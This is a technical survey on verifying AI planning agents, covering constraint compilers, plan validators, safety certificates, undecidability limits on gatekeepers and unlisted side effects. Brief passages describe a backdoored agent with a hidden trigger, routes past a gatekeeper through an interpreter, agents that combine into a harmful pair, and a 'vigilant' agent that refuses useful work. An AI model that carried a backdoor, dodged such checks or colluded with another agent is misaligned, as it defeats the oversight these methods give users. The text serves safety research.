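The planner can check an "always" constraint one state at a time, but for the other kinds it must keep track of what has happened so far. For example, a rule might allow paper.tex to go missing only after a tape has held a copy. A small *automaton*, a machine with a fixed number of states, can monitor this rule. It starts in the state "no copy yet" and moves to "copy seen" once a tape holds the file. If the file goes missing before then, the automaton moves to "broken" and stays there. The compiler stores the automaton's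 state as an extra fact, copy-seen, in the planning problem. Archiving paper.tex makes this fact true, and every action that would make paper.tex go missing requires it.

| Constraint | What the compiled problem keeps track of | How it rules out a bad plan |
| --- | --- | --- |
| always φ | Nothing | No action may lead to a state where φ is false |
| sometime φ | Whether φ has been true | The goal requires that it has |
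| at-most-once φ | Whether φ has been true | No action may make φ true a second time |
| sometime-before φ ψ | Whether ψ has been true | No action may make φ true until then |
| sometime-after φ ψ | Whether a φ is still waiting for its ψ | The goal requires that none is waiting |

TCORE, the 2021 compiler by Bonassi and colleagues, works by regression but must first *ground* the problem, that is, write out a separate copy of each action for every combination of objects it can apply to. With 10,000 file names, the action "mv", which takes two, has about 100 million copies. *Two Constraint Compilation Methods for Lifted Planning* (Mantenoglou, Bonassi and colleagues, 2025) presents two *lifted* compilers, which avoid this by leaving the variables in place, as in the formula for "rm f" above.

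LiftedTCORE applies regression to actions with variables. It first checks whether the start state breaks an "always" or "sometime-before" constraint and, if so, reports that the problem has no solution. It would report this for the "always" rule that failed because thesis.tex was already gone.

LCC, the Lifted Constraint Compiler, does not use regression. It gives every action the same extra preconditions, which prevent the action from running in a state that breaks a constraint. The planner can therefore add a step that deletes paper.tex when there is no copy, but it cannot add anything after that. The compiler also adds a final action, *fin*, which has the same preconditions and must come at the end of every plan. A plan that deletes the file and reaches its target for free space still fails, because *fin* cannot run. LCC detects a violation one step late, which is harmless if the agent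 finishes planning before it starts to act, but an agent that carried out each step as soon as it chose it would already have deleted the file.

Mantenoglou and colleagues prove that both compilers preserve the set of valid plans, apart from the added fin, so no safe plan is lost. They then tested the compilers on 280 problems from the seven domains of the latest International Planning Competition. Half had constraints about named objects, and half had constraints with "for all" or "there exists". LAMA, an ordinary planner, had half an hour for each compiled problem. They also tested LTL-C, an older lifted compiler that translates constraints into automata.

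| Compiler | Problems solved (of 280) | Actions in the compiled problem (average) | Compilation time (average) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| LCC | 246 | 8 | 0.003 s |
| TCORE | 245 | about 21,000 | 4.5 to 6 s |
| LiftedTCORE | 238 | 7 | 0.02 to 0.08 s |
| LTL-C | 158 | not reported | not reported |

LTL-C's total understates how well it does on the domains it can handle, because it cannot handle two of the seven. On the 200 problems in the other five, LTL-C solved 158, LiftedTCORE solved 165, and LCC and TCORE each solved 173.

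The new compilers did not enable LAMA to solve noticeably more problems, because LAMA grounds every problem itself and so cannot take full advantage of a compact one. The planners that could do so still have limited support for complex preconditions. On an older benchmark with hundreds of constraints per problem, TCORE did best. The new compilers' clear advantage is that they produce shorter problems, which Mantenoglou and colleagues point out are easier to understand and debug. For a safety rule, this may matter more than speed. A person can read seven actions to check that each has the right precondition, but reading 21,000 would be impractical.

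### Checking the finished plan

The proofs about LiftedTCORE and LCC cover the algorithms, but the programs that implement them could still contain errors, and so could the planner. A plan validator protects against both by checking the finished plan against the original problem and its constraints. Beginning at the start state, it checks each action's preconditions, applies the action's effects, and tests the constraints on the new state. After the last action, it also tests the goal. VAL, a widely used validator for PDDL plans, works this way.

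A validator for dont-disturb constraints would catch the plan that the disavow rule missed. It would record that draft.tex was on tape at the start and, after the last action, find the file neither on tape nor on disk. The planner's error would not affect this check, because the validator does not use the planner's reasoning.

A validator only has to check one plan from start to finish, so the validator itself is simple enough to verify. Researchers have written one for classical plans in Isabelle/HOL, a program that checks mathematical proofs, and proved that the validator accepts only valid plans.

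If a planner reports that no safe plan exists, the validator has no plan to check, so the user has to trust the planner's result or run another planner.

### From tests to proven bounds

A validator can check a classical plan by simulating it step by step, because the plan has only one possible course. Guaranteed-safe AI is meant for systems that react to what they observe in environments that involve chance, and these systems can behave in too many ways to list. Dalrymple and colleagues rank verifiers for such systems by the strength of their guarantees.

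| Level | What the verifier does |
| --- | --- |
| 0 | Gives no quantitative guarantee |
| 1 | Runs whatever tests seem useful |
| 2 | Runs a standard set of tests, so that results are comparable |
| 3 | Fills in test templates at random to cover more cases |
| 4 | Generates inputs automatically and adapts them to the system's responses |
| 5 | Does the same with access to the system's internal states |
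| 6 | Samples in a way that would cover every input if it ran forever |
| 7 | Combines levels 5 and 6, looking first where trouble is most likely |
| 8 | Also gives a figure for how much remains uncovered after a finite time |
| 9 | Proves an upper bound on the probability of failure, which may be zero |
| 10 | Does so with a proof short enough for people to read and check |

Dalrymple and colleagues consider only levels 8 to 10 strong. Suppose a disk agent deletes everything if the disk contains a file with one particular twenty-letter name, and otherwise behaves well. There are about 2 × 10²⁸ such names, so tests at levels 1 to 4 will almost certainly miss the right one. Level 5 may do better if the agent's internal states reveal the name, but Dalrymple and colleagues note that somebody could plant a backdoor that is cryptographically hard to detect without knowing its trigger. At levels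 6 and 7 the verifier would eventually find the name, but after a week of sampling nobody could tell whether it had covered half of the names or almost none.

From level 8 upwards, the verifier gives a figure that is valid when it stops. For this agent, a level 8 verifier would have to report that nearly all names remain untested. Even a small untested share would not by itself limit the risk, because an attacker might choose exactly those inputs. At level 9, the verifier reasons about the agent's behaviour on all inputs at once. However, the 2024 definition allows guarantees that hold only in the limit, so a system at level 6 or 7 might count as guaranteed safe without having a strong guarantee.

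### A certificate in full

One way to reach level 9 is to assign a number to every state as a measure of danger. Let B be a function on the states of the world model, and let s₀ be the start state. B is a certificate if it meets three conditions:

1. B(s) ≥ 0 in every state s.
2. B(s) ≥ 1 in every unsafe state.
3. From every state s, the expected value of B after the next step is at most B(s).

The probability that the system ever reaches an unsafe state is then at most B(s₀).

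To prove this, imagine stopping each run at the first unsafe state it reaches, so that B keeps its value from then on. By the third condition, the expected value of B can only fall or stay the same from step to step, so after n steps it is still at most B(s₀). Now consider all the possible runs at that point. Those that have reached an unsafe state have a value of at least 1, and the rest have a value of at least 0. The expected value is therefore at least the probability of having reached an unsafe state, which gives:

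P(unsafe within n steps) ≤ expected value of B after n steps ≤ B(s₀)

The bound on the right does not depend on n, so it also holds for runs that never end. Probability theorists call a quantity that never rises in expectation a *supermartingale*.

Suppose the disk agent copies paper.tex to tape and reads the copy back to test it. In 90% of attempts, the copy is good and passes the test. In 9.995%, the test fails and the agent tries again. In the remaining 0.005%, the copy passes although nobody will be able to read it later. Once a copy has passed, the agent deletes the original. We assume that a good copy stays good. A possible certificate is:

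| State | B |
| --- | --- |
| paper.tex is on disk and no copy has passed the test | 0.0001 |
| A good copy has passed, before or after the deletion | 0 |
| An unreadable copy has passed and paper.tex is still on disk | 1 |
| paper.tex is lost (unsafe) | 1 |

The first two conditions hold at a glance. For the third, only the first row requires any arithmetic. The expected value after one attempt is

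0.9 × 0 + 0.09995 × 0.0001 + 0.00005 × 1 ≈ 0.00006

which is below 0.0001. In the other rows, B never changes. The chance of ever losing the paper is therefore at most 1 in 10,000, which meets the probabilistic file rule. The agent may need one attempt or fifty, and the check does not have to go through these cases separately.

The exact probability is about 0.000056, so the certificate overstates the risk, which is allowed. If the first row had contained 0.00005, the expected value after an attempt would have been about 0.000055. Because this is higher than 0.00005, the check would have rejected the certificate. A rejection means only that this certificate fails to prove the agent safe, not that the agent is dangerous.

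If a world model gives a set of probabilities, the third condition must hold for every one of them. If the drive's rate of unreadable copies is between 0 and 0.005%, and every other attempt is either good or repeated, the calculation above covers the worst case.

If the system is deterministic, the certificate B can be 0 on one group of states and 1 on all others. The conditions then require that the system start in the group, that no action lead out of it, and that it contain no unsafe state. Weld and Etzioni's test uses the same reasoning, where the group is the set of states that satisfy the protected condition.

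### Whose code has to be right

With Weld and Etzioni's method, the user must trust the whole planner, including the code for the four responses. With compilation, the user must also trust the compiler. With a validator, the user needs to trust only the validator, the model and the written condition. For systems that react to events, a certificate likewise removes the need to trust the search for B, because the checker rejects any faulty certificate the search produces.

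Dalrymple and colleagues estimate that a few hundred lines of human-written code can check formal proofs. People can read that code instead of the proof, so level 9 is enough. The Signal proof has 5.3 million lines, too many for people to read, which rules out level 10, but a small program can check them. In the disk example, the checker only has to do the sum for each row. For models with very many states, it must prove the inequality for whole groups of states at once.

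An AI system that is good at finding proofs might itself be dangerous, so Dalrymple and colleagues suggest training one only on mathematics and computer science. It would interact only with a theorem prover, a program that accepts or rejects formal proofs, and would add the results to a growing library. One model would translate statements from the literature into formal language, another would search for proofs, and both would learn from the successes. They expect this system to have little information about the outside world and correspondingly little scope for seeking power there.

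### Safe plans that a sound check rejects

Weld and Etzioni accepted that their test would sometimes reject a harmless plan. The number of harmless plans a sound check rejects depends on how crude the check is. In simulations for *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program*, Pérez-Acle (2026) examined every possible machine of a simple kind with three, four or five internal states. The crudest sound rule accepts a machine only if the forbidden operation appears nowhere in it. It accepted 71.9% of the safe machines with three states but only 47.3% of those with five. An exact check was possible for all the machines, so the rule caused these rejections, not a limit of logic.

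For programs in general, there is such a limit. Pérez-Acle considers a gatekeeper that must decide from a program's code whether it may run, and makes three assumptions:

- The programs can express any computation, and nothing limits their running time or memory.
- The rule concerns only what a program visibly does, such as performing a forbidden operation.
- Every approval must rest on finite evidence that a machine can check.

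The gatekeeper may read the code and study it for any length of time. Under these assumptions, no gatekeeper can approve all the safe programs and none of the unsafe ones. For example, a script might run an arbitrary computation and then delete paper.tex if the computation ends. The script is safe exactly when the computation runs forever, so a perfect gatekeeper could identify every computation that runs forever. Alan Turing's work on the halting problem implies that no method can do this.

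In one of Pérez-Acle's examples, a script tries the even numbers from 4 upwards and deletes the file if it finds one that is not the sum of two primes. Goldbach conjectured in the eighteenth century that no such number exists. If he was right, the script is harmless, but nobody has proved or disproved the conjecture.

For prohibitions, the limit applies only to confirming obedience. If a script deletes the file, anyone can confirm the violation by running it long enough. For the confidentiality rule about the disk agent's log, an observer cannot always confirm either obedience or violation, at least when they see only the order of the entries and not their timing. Two logs that match so far may differ in the next entry, and a log that has stopped looks the same as one that is slow.

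Franco and Gershenson (2026), in *Pandora's Toolbox or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified*, reach a similar result for AI agents. They model an agent as a fixed language model that can run any program on a general-purpose computer. They count a program as dangerous if it behaves the same way as a known dangerous program, even if its code looks different. No algorithmic guardrail between the model and the computer can be both sound and complete, blocking every dangerous program and nothing else. This follows from Rice's theorem, which states that no algorithm can decide any non-trivial question about what programs compute.

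Both results concern the worst case and assume unlimited time. Limiting time and memory makes the question decidable, but answering it can still take a great deal of computation. Pérez-Acle shows that a checker that always correctly predicts what a program does in its first T steps must itself run for roughly T steps on some programs. His proof uses a program that runs the checker and then does the opposite of what the checker predicts. Franco and Gershenson find that checking an agent with limited memory is PSPACE-complete, so every known method takes exponential time in the worst case. Deciding whether a classical planning problem has a solution is also PSPACE-complete, yet planners still solve many large problems.

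Hard cases also seem to be rare among programs not designed to be hard. Pérez-Acle generated 2.2 million random programs and ran each for a limited number of steps. An 8-step test missed 30.2% of the unsafe programs with 24 instructions, but a 128-step test missed none of the unsafe programs, whatever their length. This is reassuring about accidents but provides little evidence about a capable system that tries to get a harmful program past the gatekeeper.

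### Designing for verification

Neither theorem applies to a classical plan, because the plan is a finite list of actions that the validator can check one by one. The theorems apply when the proposer submits programs with unrestricted loops. The usual reply is that the gatekeeper can reject such programs, since it only has to approve enough safe programs for the task, not every safe program.

Several existing systems work this way. Pérez-Acle cites eBPF, a mechanism for adding small programs to the core of an operating system. Its verifier admits only programs that it can prove safe, so programmers have to write code that it can verify. With *proof-carrying code*, whoever proposes a program must also supply a proof that it is safe. A runtime monitor instead intercepts each forbidden operation when the program attempts it. For the disk agent, a monitor could check for a tape copy before every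 deletion. It would not need to predict what a script will do, but it might stop one halfway through.

Dalrymple and colleagues would apply the same principle to AI systems. Engineers could take verification into account while training a neural network, instead of verifying it after training. They could also replace the network, or important parts of it, with ordinary software that does the same job and is easier to verify.

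Franco and Gershenson object to complete verification after the fact, though they do not dispute that people can build safe agents. They identify two ways a restricted design can fail. First, the restriction is useless if the permitted tools include an interpreter, which runs any program it receives as data. A disk agent that may not use "rm" but may run Python scripts can still delete every file. Second, agents that are safe on their own can be dangerous together. One agent might only send the number 7, while another deletes a file only when it receives a 7. Verifying each alone would reveal no danger, so the verifier has to examine them as a single system.

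How much usefulness a restricted design loses depends on which safe programs it rejects. A gatekeeper that demands a proof will reject the Goldbach script, but the user with the full disk doesn't need that script. The loss comes from rejecting ordinary clean-up scripts that would have done no harm but whose proposer could not supply a proof.

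## What a written specification leaves out

Suppose the user with the full disk has adopted the backup rule, so every file must either still exist or have a copy on tape. The agent copies paper.tex to tape before deleting it, and a validator confirms that each step obeys the rule. The next morning, a hundred old messages are missing from the user's mailbox. The mailbox is a single file and it still exists, so removing messages from it broke no rule. Everyone on the network can now read a confidential report, because the agent opened the report's folder to give the tape program access. The nightly backup has also failed, because the agent's copies filled the tape.

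The validator worked correctly, because whether a plan satisfies a constraint depends only on the facts that the constraint mentions. If two plans produce the same history for those facts, a correct check gives both the same result, whatever else the plans do. The backup rule mentions only which files are on disk and which are on tape, so the contents of the mailbox, the permissions and the free space on the tape can't affect the result. A longer list of prohibitions would still permit every change to a fact that none of its rules mentions.

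A planner that looks for short plans will often use this freedom. For example, making a folder readable to everyone might take one command, while giving only the tape program access might take three. Without a rule about permissions, the planner will choose the shorter plan.

Planning researchers call a change a *side effect* if a plan causes it but it is not part of the goal. Most side effects are harmless. For instance, every copy alters the tape's record of when it was last used. But the harmful ones are hard to identify without a complete list.

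### How the gaps arise

When people write planning models by hand, they usually write the model and the goal together for one task. The model then contains little that the goal ignores. Klassen, McIlraith and Muise (2022), in *An AI Safety Threat from Learned Planning Models*, argue that this will change if programs learn the models from data and other people set the goals. They describe six ways in which a goal can end up incomplete. For the disk agent, these might be:

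- The user does not know that the side effect can happen, for example that removing a message also removes its attachments.
- The user misunderstands a term in the model. The term "old" may apply to any file older than a month, when the user has years in mind.
- The model has a term for permissions, but the user has never come across it and so writes no rule about them.
- The model has no term for permissions, so nobody can write the rule.
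- The model wrongly shows the side effect as impossible, and the user relies on that.
- The user expects common sense. A human assistant would not delete somebody's mail to make room on a disk.

Learned models could also help, because a model with thousands of facts may represent side effects that the user never considered, giving the planner a chance to detect them. Standard benchmarks don't show whether planners would do so. The International Planning Competition treats each goal as a complete statement of what people want, so its scores don't measure whether plans avoid unlisted harm.

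### What Weld and Etzioni left open

The full tape is an example of a consumed resource. A dont-disturb rule that protected every free gigabyte of tape would forbid all copying, since each copy uses some. The user wants the tape used sparingly, which was the purpose of the min-consume constraint that Weld and Etzioni postponed. A fixed quota, such as "leave 50 gigabytes free", is easy to check, but whoever writes it has to foresee which resource to protect and how much of it to leave.

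Dont-disturb constraints also can't be weighed against other goals. If the agent can save the company's accounts only by deleting one holiday photo that has no backup, it must refuse. Weld and Etzioni asked whether an agent could handle such trade-offs without the heavy computation that decision theory requires, and left the question unanswered.

Weld and Etzioni gave more space to harm through inaction. A dont-disturb constraint restricts only the agent, so the agent may stand by while the user types a command that wipes a folder. They called an agent *vigilant* if it prevents people from harming themselves. A message asking you to confirm that you want to delete all your files is a primitive form of vigilance. They sketched an extension in which each constraint specifies whom it covers: the agent itself, a particular person or everyone.

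They then listed reasons to doubt their own proposal. The agent has no description of what other users are trying to achieve, so it might undo changes somebody made on purpose. It can't easily tell when a person has finished working, so it might tidy up too soon. They expected users to find a vigilant agent extremely annoying. It might also turn down useful work and spend all its time looking for dangers to prevent.

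### Counting what a plan spoils for others

*Planning to Avoid Side Effects* (Klassen, McIlraith and colleagues, 2022) supplies part of what Weld and Etzioni's vigilant agent lacked by including a description of other agents' goals. The planner uses that description to limit the harm its plan does to whoever acts next.

They compare several measures of side effects. The simplest is the number of facts that a plan has changed by the end, apart from those the goal asked for. Another is the number of goals that other agents could have reached before the plan but cannot reach after it. Let H be a list of pairs, each consisting of a goal g and an agent i that might pursue it, and let w(g, i) be the weight of the pair. At the start, every agent on the list can reach its goal. The score of a plan π is then:

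score(π) = sum of w(g, i) over all pairs in H for which agent i cannot reach g after π

If each weight is the probability that agent i will act next and will want g, the plan with the lowest score is the most likely to leave the next agent's goal achievable. Klassen and colleagues also use a stricter measure, which counts how many of other agents' specific plans stop working, even if those agents could reach their goals another way.

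They compute these plans by compiling the problem into one that an ordinary cost-minimising planner can solve. To count changed facts, the compiler adds an action called *end*, which the planner can use only when the goal is true. The planner must then tick off every fact that the goal does not mention. Each changed fact adds 1 to the plan's cost and unchanged facts add nothing, so the lowest-cost plan changes the fewest facts. To count blocked goals, the planner saves a copy of the final state and searches for a way another agent could reach its goal from there. Finding one adds nothing to the cost, but giving up adds the goal's weight. The planner then restores the saved state and tries the next goal.

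In the disk example, the list might include a colleague's goal of having tonight's backup on the tape. A plan that first copies the whole disk leaves too little room for that backup and gets a penalty of 1, while a plan that copies only paper.tex gets no penalty. This works without a rule about tape space, but the model still has to record tape space, and somebody has to think of the colleague.

Klassen and colleagues tested the method on a puzzle of their own and on three standard planning domains. In the puzzle, a robot truck crosses a grid to reach a factory and leaks oil on every cell it touches. A beaver may want to reach a tree or some wood, and a raccoon may want to reach a fountain, but neither can cross an oily cell. The truck can clean up to three cells. It blocks all three goals if it drives straight to the factory, but only one if it cleans the right cells.

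Ordinary planning blocked other agents' goals in three of ten problems, not counting two others that only added irrelevant objects. The table shows those three and *floortile-a*.

| Problem | Other agents' goals | Blocked by an ordinary plan | Blocked when the plan changes the fewest facts | Blocked when the plan blocks the fewest goals |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| wildlife | 3 | 3 | 3 | 1 |
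| floortile-a | 2 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| floortile-c | 4 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| storage-c | 4 | 2 | 0 | 0 |

Changing as little as possible was an unreliable substitute for considering others. In the wildlife puzzle, it reduced the number of changed facts from 17 to 13 and still blocked every animal's goal. In floortile-a, it reduced the number from 6 to 2 but blocked a goal that the ordinary plan had left open. Counting changes gives every fact equal weight, but one oily cell in a narrow passage can do more harm than ten in a corner.

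The measure based on other agents' plans made a larger difference. Across the ten problems, the other agents had 52 plans in total. Ordinary planning spoiled 40 of them, planning to change the fewest facts spoiled 33, and directly minimising spoiled plans reduced the number to 11. All the other methods took at least ten times as long as ordinary planning, which needed about half a second per problem.

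The researchers listed the other agents' goals by hand and included facts such as oil in the models. The experiments therefore show that a planner can respect listed interests, but they don't test whether it could discover interests itself. The method also assumes that the other agents wait until the first has finished, and it considers only the next goal, not a series of them. Klassen and colleagues warn that a robot might protect the listed goals by disrupting the environment further, and so block goals that nobody listed.

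### Asking before changing anything

In *On Querying for Safe Optimality in Factored Markov Decision Processes*, Zhang, Durfee and Singh (2018) let the agent change only the features of its environment that the user has explicitly permitted, rather than anything the user hasn't forbidden. If the user forgets to mention the mailbox, the agent leaves it alone, so the omission makes the agent less useful instead of more dangerous.

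Because a strict list of permissions can leave only slow plans, the agent may ask the user about features they have not mentioned. It chooses the questions that make its largest possible regret as small as possible, a rule called *minimax regret*. Regret is how much worse the agent's plan is than the best plan it could have followed had it known every answer.

For example, suppose the disk agent is allowed to ask the user only one question. Its only permitted plan takes 60 minutes. Emptying the browser cache would take 5 minutes and compressing old mail would take 20, but the user has permitted neither. If the agent asks about the mail and the user refuses, it has to follow the 60-minute plan. The user might have allowed it to empty the cache, so its regret could be as high as 55 minutes. If it asks about the cache and the user refuses, its regret could be at most 40 minutes, because the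 user might have allowed it to compress the mail, so the agent asks about the cache. Zhang and colleagues report that their method is faster than a more exhaustive search and finds better questions than the best known heuristic.

The 2018 agent already knew one safe plan and asked questions only to find a better one. Zhang, Durfee and Singh (2020), in *Querying to Find a Safe Policy Under Uncertain Safety Constraints*, drop the assumption that a safe plan is known. In their example, a robot has to reach a switch, but every route either dirties a carpet, or moves a box and opens a door. The robot tries to ask as few questions as possible, on average, before it either finds a safe route or proves that none exists.

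The order of the questions affects how many the robot has to ask. Suppose those are the only two routes, and each of the three changes independently has an even chance of being acceptable. A robot that asks about the carpet first needs 1.75 questions on average, compared with 2.25 if it starts with the box, because it can stop asking as soon as it has permission to dirty the carpet. Zhang and colleagues found that their method asks fewer questions than greedy heuristics and takes less computation than brute force.

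Neither agent can ask about a feature that its model lacks. *Avoiding Negative Side Effects* (Saisubramanian, Kamar and Zilberstein, 2022) describes a robot that dirties a rug by pushing a box over it, because nothing in its model connects the box with dirt. The remedies it studies are learning from the user's feedback and changing the environment. An administrator could change the disk agent's environment by making the mail folder read-only before the agent starts.

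A user can also compensate for a gap in the model by choosing among finished plans. Klassen, McIlraith and Muise point to earlier work in which a planner generates a diverse set of plans and the user picks one. A user who sees "compress the mail archive" might remember that the old mail program can't open compressed files, which the model leaves out. Choosing among plans takes more of the user's time than answering a question about the cache.

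### Harm compared with what?

Any rule about harm needs a *baseline*, a situation to compare the result with. Dont-disturb uses the start state. This works if the agent is the only cause of change, but on a shared computer a colleague might delete her own draft while the agent is running. Because the draft was safe at the start, the run violates the constraint even though the agent did nothing wrong. To guarantee the constraint, the agent would have to lock the colleague out.

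Klassen and colleagues quote a warning from *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Dario Amodei and others, 2016) that an agent penalised for every difference from the start state will avoid making changes itself and also resist natural changes and other agents' actions.

A different baseline is what would have happened if the agent had done nothing. Ammann gives an upper bound on the probability of harm relative to this case as an example of a specification. One way to write it is:

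P(harm if the agent acts) − P(harm if the agent does nothing) ≤ ε

where ε is the permitted increase in risk. If the colleague would have deleted her draft anyway, her deletion raises both probabilities equally and cancels out. The comparison also makes sense of an ageing disk that has a 2% chance of failing and destroying files this year. An agent that leaves the disk alone would break an absolute limit of 1 in 10,000, but it adds nothing to the risk.

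This baseline fails when the agent's job is to prevent harm. If the disk agent normally makes the nightly backup, an agent that skips it passes, because the files are as exposed as they would be if the agent did nothing. An agent could also rescue files from a failing disk, delete them a week later to free space, and still pass, because the files would have been lost without it. To exclude such cases, the author could replace "does nothing" with "does its usual job properly", but then somebody has to specify the usual job.

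Other researchers judge side effects by comparing what remains possible after the agent acts. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2020), in *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks*, give an agent an extra reward for preserving its ability to carry out future tasks. They designed the reward so that the agent has no incentive to interfere with changes it did not cause, but they leave environments that involve chance to later work.

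Preserving an agent's own abilities may not preserve those of others. Klassen and colleagues describe a tall robot that puts an object on a high shelf, where the robot can still reach it but shorter agents cannot. Similarly, a disk agent with administrator rights could lock the user out of a folder without losing any access itself.

Counting other agents' goals would detect the locked folder. It might not detect the opposite mistake, in which the agent makes every file public, because everyone can still open the files they could open before and some people can open more. The measure would register harm only if the list of goals included keeping the confidential report secret.

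### Gaps in verified software

Formally verified software can still have bugs. In *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues (2017) examined IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar, three systems that each run on several computers working together and have machine-checked proofs. Through code review and testing, they found 16 bugs. Some crashed servers, some returned incorrect results to clients, and some invalidated the verified guarantees. They trace the bugs to violations of assumptions on which the verified parts relied.

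MIT's lecture notes on this study, *Study of correctness of verified systems*, list what such systems rely on without proof, including the operating system, the use of the verification tools and the specifications themselves. A specification can be too weak or too strong. For example, the notes consider whether a request takes effect at most once. Suppose a client asks a server to add a payment to a ledger, receives no reply and sends the request again. If the specification doesn't cover repeated requests, a server that records the payment twice can still be proved correct.

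The study is nine years old, but its finding matters more as proofs grow, because trust then concentrates in the specifications and assumptions, as Ammann argues.

Language models now write specifications as well as code and proofs. Lahiri (2026), in *Intent Formalization*, discusses one that GPT-4, an OpenAI model from 2023, wrote in Dafny, a programming language with a built-in verifier. The program was supposed to return the elements that two lists, a and b, have in common. The specification required the result to contain no repeats and to satisfy:

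for every x: if x is in the result, then x is in a and x is in b

The empty list satisfies this specification whatever a and b contain, so a program that always returns an empty list would pass verification. Expert reviewers had nevertheless labelled the specification "strong". Replacing "if" with "if and only if" corrects it by requiring the result to include every common element.

An automatic test found the fault. It checks that the specification accepts a known correct output for a given input, then corrupts that output and checks that the specification rejects it. For the lists [1, 2, 3] and [2, 3, 4], the correct result is [2, 3]. Four corrupted versions might be [2], the empty list, [2, 3, 4] and [2, 2, 3]. The faulty specification rejects only the last two, so it scores 50%, while the corrected one rejects all four. In the same evaluation, automatic tests exposed three specifications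 with wrong labels and two with copy-and-paste inconsistencies, all of which the human reviewers had missed.

Safety rules need different corrupted cases from program specifications, because a program that returns nothing is useless, but a disk agent that does nothing ought to satisfy a dont-disturb constraint. To test the backup rule, its author could start from an acceptable run and add changes the user would mind, such as deleting paper.tex without a copy, emptying it, removing old mail, exposing the confidential report or filling the tape. The rule rejects only the first, so it scores 1 out of 5. The low score is useful, but somebody had to think of the other four changes. Lahiri acknowledges this limit when he writes that only the user can say whether a specification is correct.

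He also reports that conditions written by language models caught one in eight of several hundred real bugs from large Java projects, including some that Daikon, an established tool, had missed. GPT-4 wrote much better conditions than GPT-3.5. The figures come from a 2024 study, and current models would probably do better, but the result shows how much a sensible-looking condition can leave out.

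### Testing the proposed remedies

Dalrymple and colleagues expect specifications to be difficult to write, though they propose several ways to reduce the difficulty. They give the example of a chatbot that must never give harmful advice. Whether advice turns out to be harmful can depend on many facts about the world, so the rule needs a very detailed world model, and people disagree about what counts as harm. The developers could instead forbid advice that the chatbot "believes" is harmful, but they would then need a reliable way to extract beliefs from a system whose workings they can't inspect.

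Specifying the whole system helps when the harm is easy to describe and the components are not, as with the self-driving car that must not hit anything. It doesn't help if the author overlooks a kind of harm. For example, the backup rule already applies to everything the disk agent does, but it leaves out the mail.

**Conservative conditions** are sufficient for safety without being necessary. One example is requiring that an AI system have no incentive to influence any part of the outside world. That might suit a system that only proves theorems, but a disk agent has to change the disk. A less strict condition would let the agent delete files in a scratch folder and change nothing else. This would have prevented all three accidents at the start of this section, without separate rules for mail, permissions or tape. But if emptying the scratch folder doesn't bring disk use below 90%, the agent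 must refuse or ask for more freedom. The condition also can't rule out changes to things the model doesn't represent.

One way to reduce omissions is to use several specifications, or a probability distribution over them. If three authors each have a 30% chance of forgetting the mail and their oversights are independent, the chance that all three forget it is 2.7%. If they worked from the same template, that chance could be close to 30%.

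A system can also learn a distribution over specifications from people's behaviour, but Dalrymple and colleagues note that most sources of data cannot uniquely identify a person's preferences, even in unlimited quantities. A user who always copies files before deleting them may care about the files or may be following company policy. A distribution can include both explanations, which is safer than picking one, but it does not protect the mail if every specification in it omits the mail.

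AI systems could suggest and criticise specifications. Dalrymple and colleagues propose that they could also generate cases on which two candidate specifications disagree. TiCoder, a system Lahiri helped develop, does something similar with programs. It generates several candidate programs from a request, looks for inputs on which they give different outputs, and asks the user which output is right. If the user wants the shared elements of two lists, TiCoder might ask whether [1, 2, 2] and [2, 2, 3] should give [2, 2]. If the user says no, it discards the candidates that keep duplicates.

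In a study with 15 professional developers, the share of correct judgements about AI-written code rose from 40% to 84% with TiCoder. But the study was small and used self-contained benchmark problems. According to Lahiri, such problems lack features of real software such as side effects, changing state and simultaneous processes. The method also depends on candidate programs disagreeing, so if every candidate treats old mail as disposable, the user never gets a question about it.

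Ammann wants tools that would help people put unspoken requirements into words and show auditors edge cases, counterexamples and hidden assumptions. Her thesis presents these as capabilities for the programme to develop, so it doesn't yet provide evidence that they work.

Ammann's programme also seeks ways for diverse groups to deliberate over acceptable risks, and bargaining methods that work when people's preferences are only partly known. These methods suit questions about thresholds and trade-offs that no proof can answer, such as whether a 1 in 10,000 chance of losing a file is low enough, or how many holiday photos the company's accounts are worth. Voting on a threshold does not add a missing rule, but a wider discussion might, since the colleague who needs the tape every night is likely to point out that the proposed rule ignores her.

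### What planning had already tried

Planning research had tried versions of four of these remedies before the 2024 paper.

| Remedy | Version in planning | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Whole-system rule | Dont-disturb constraints | One rule covers every action, but only for the facts it mentions |
| Conservative condition | Permission for each feature that may change | Omissions become refusals or questions |
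| Several specifications | Weighted list of other agents' possible goals | Plans block fewer of the listed goals |
| Help from a program | Questions chosen by the agent | Fewer questions than simple heuristics need |

This work has no counterpart to public deliberation. Weld and Etzioni leave the choice of constraints to whoever sets up the problem, and Klassen and colleagues do the same with the weights.

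The permission list handled omissions best because it is safe by default for every feature in the model. The other methods needed somebody to name what to protect. None of the planners could suggest on its own that people care about their mail, but a language model could propose a rule about it before anything goes wrong. AI assistance therefore has the most room to improve on planning's results, although the evidence for it so far comes mainly from small programming problems.

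## How errors in planning models arise and are found

Even a rule with no omissions protects the user's files only if the planning model correctly predicts what each action does. Planning researchers have long known that such predictions can be wrong about what an action leaves unchanged, what it changes indirectly and what it needs to work.

### Three old difficulties

The *frame problem* is the difficulty of stating everything that an action does not change. Copying paper.tex to tape does not change the mailbox, the permissions or any other file. A model with 20 actions and 1,000 facts has 20,000 action-fact pairs, and almost all of them would need a statement that the action leaves the fact unchanged. Planning languages avoid this with the convention that a fact keeps its value unless the action's description lists a change. An omitted change is therefore treated as no change. For example,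 if the modeller forgets that copying uses up space on the tape, the model predicts that the free space stays the same.

The *ramification problem* concerns the indirect effects of actions. Suppose the model contains the fact builds(thesis), which is true when the thesis typesets without errors. The thesis consists of a text, a bibliography and forty figures. Deleting one figure with "rm" makes the fact false, even though the text is unchanged. A general law could state once that the thesis builds only if all its files are on the disk, but the planner would then have to derive the consequences of each action by logical inference.

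Weld and Etzioni avoid this inference by banning such laws, but the author must then list every change by hand. Their notation reduces this work a little, because an effect can have a condition or cover all objects of a kind. For example, one line under "rm" can state that if the deleted file belongs to a document, the document no longer builds. But "mv", the editor and any action added later need their own lines. With 20 actions and 50 facts that depend on other facts, the author must consider 1,000 combinations, where 50 general laws might have been enough. Dont-disturb constraints spared the author from repeating a safety rule in every action's preconditions, but the ban on laws requires the same kind of repetition in the effects.

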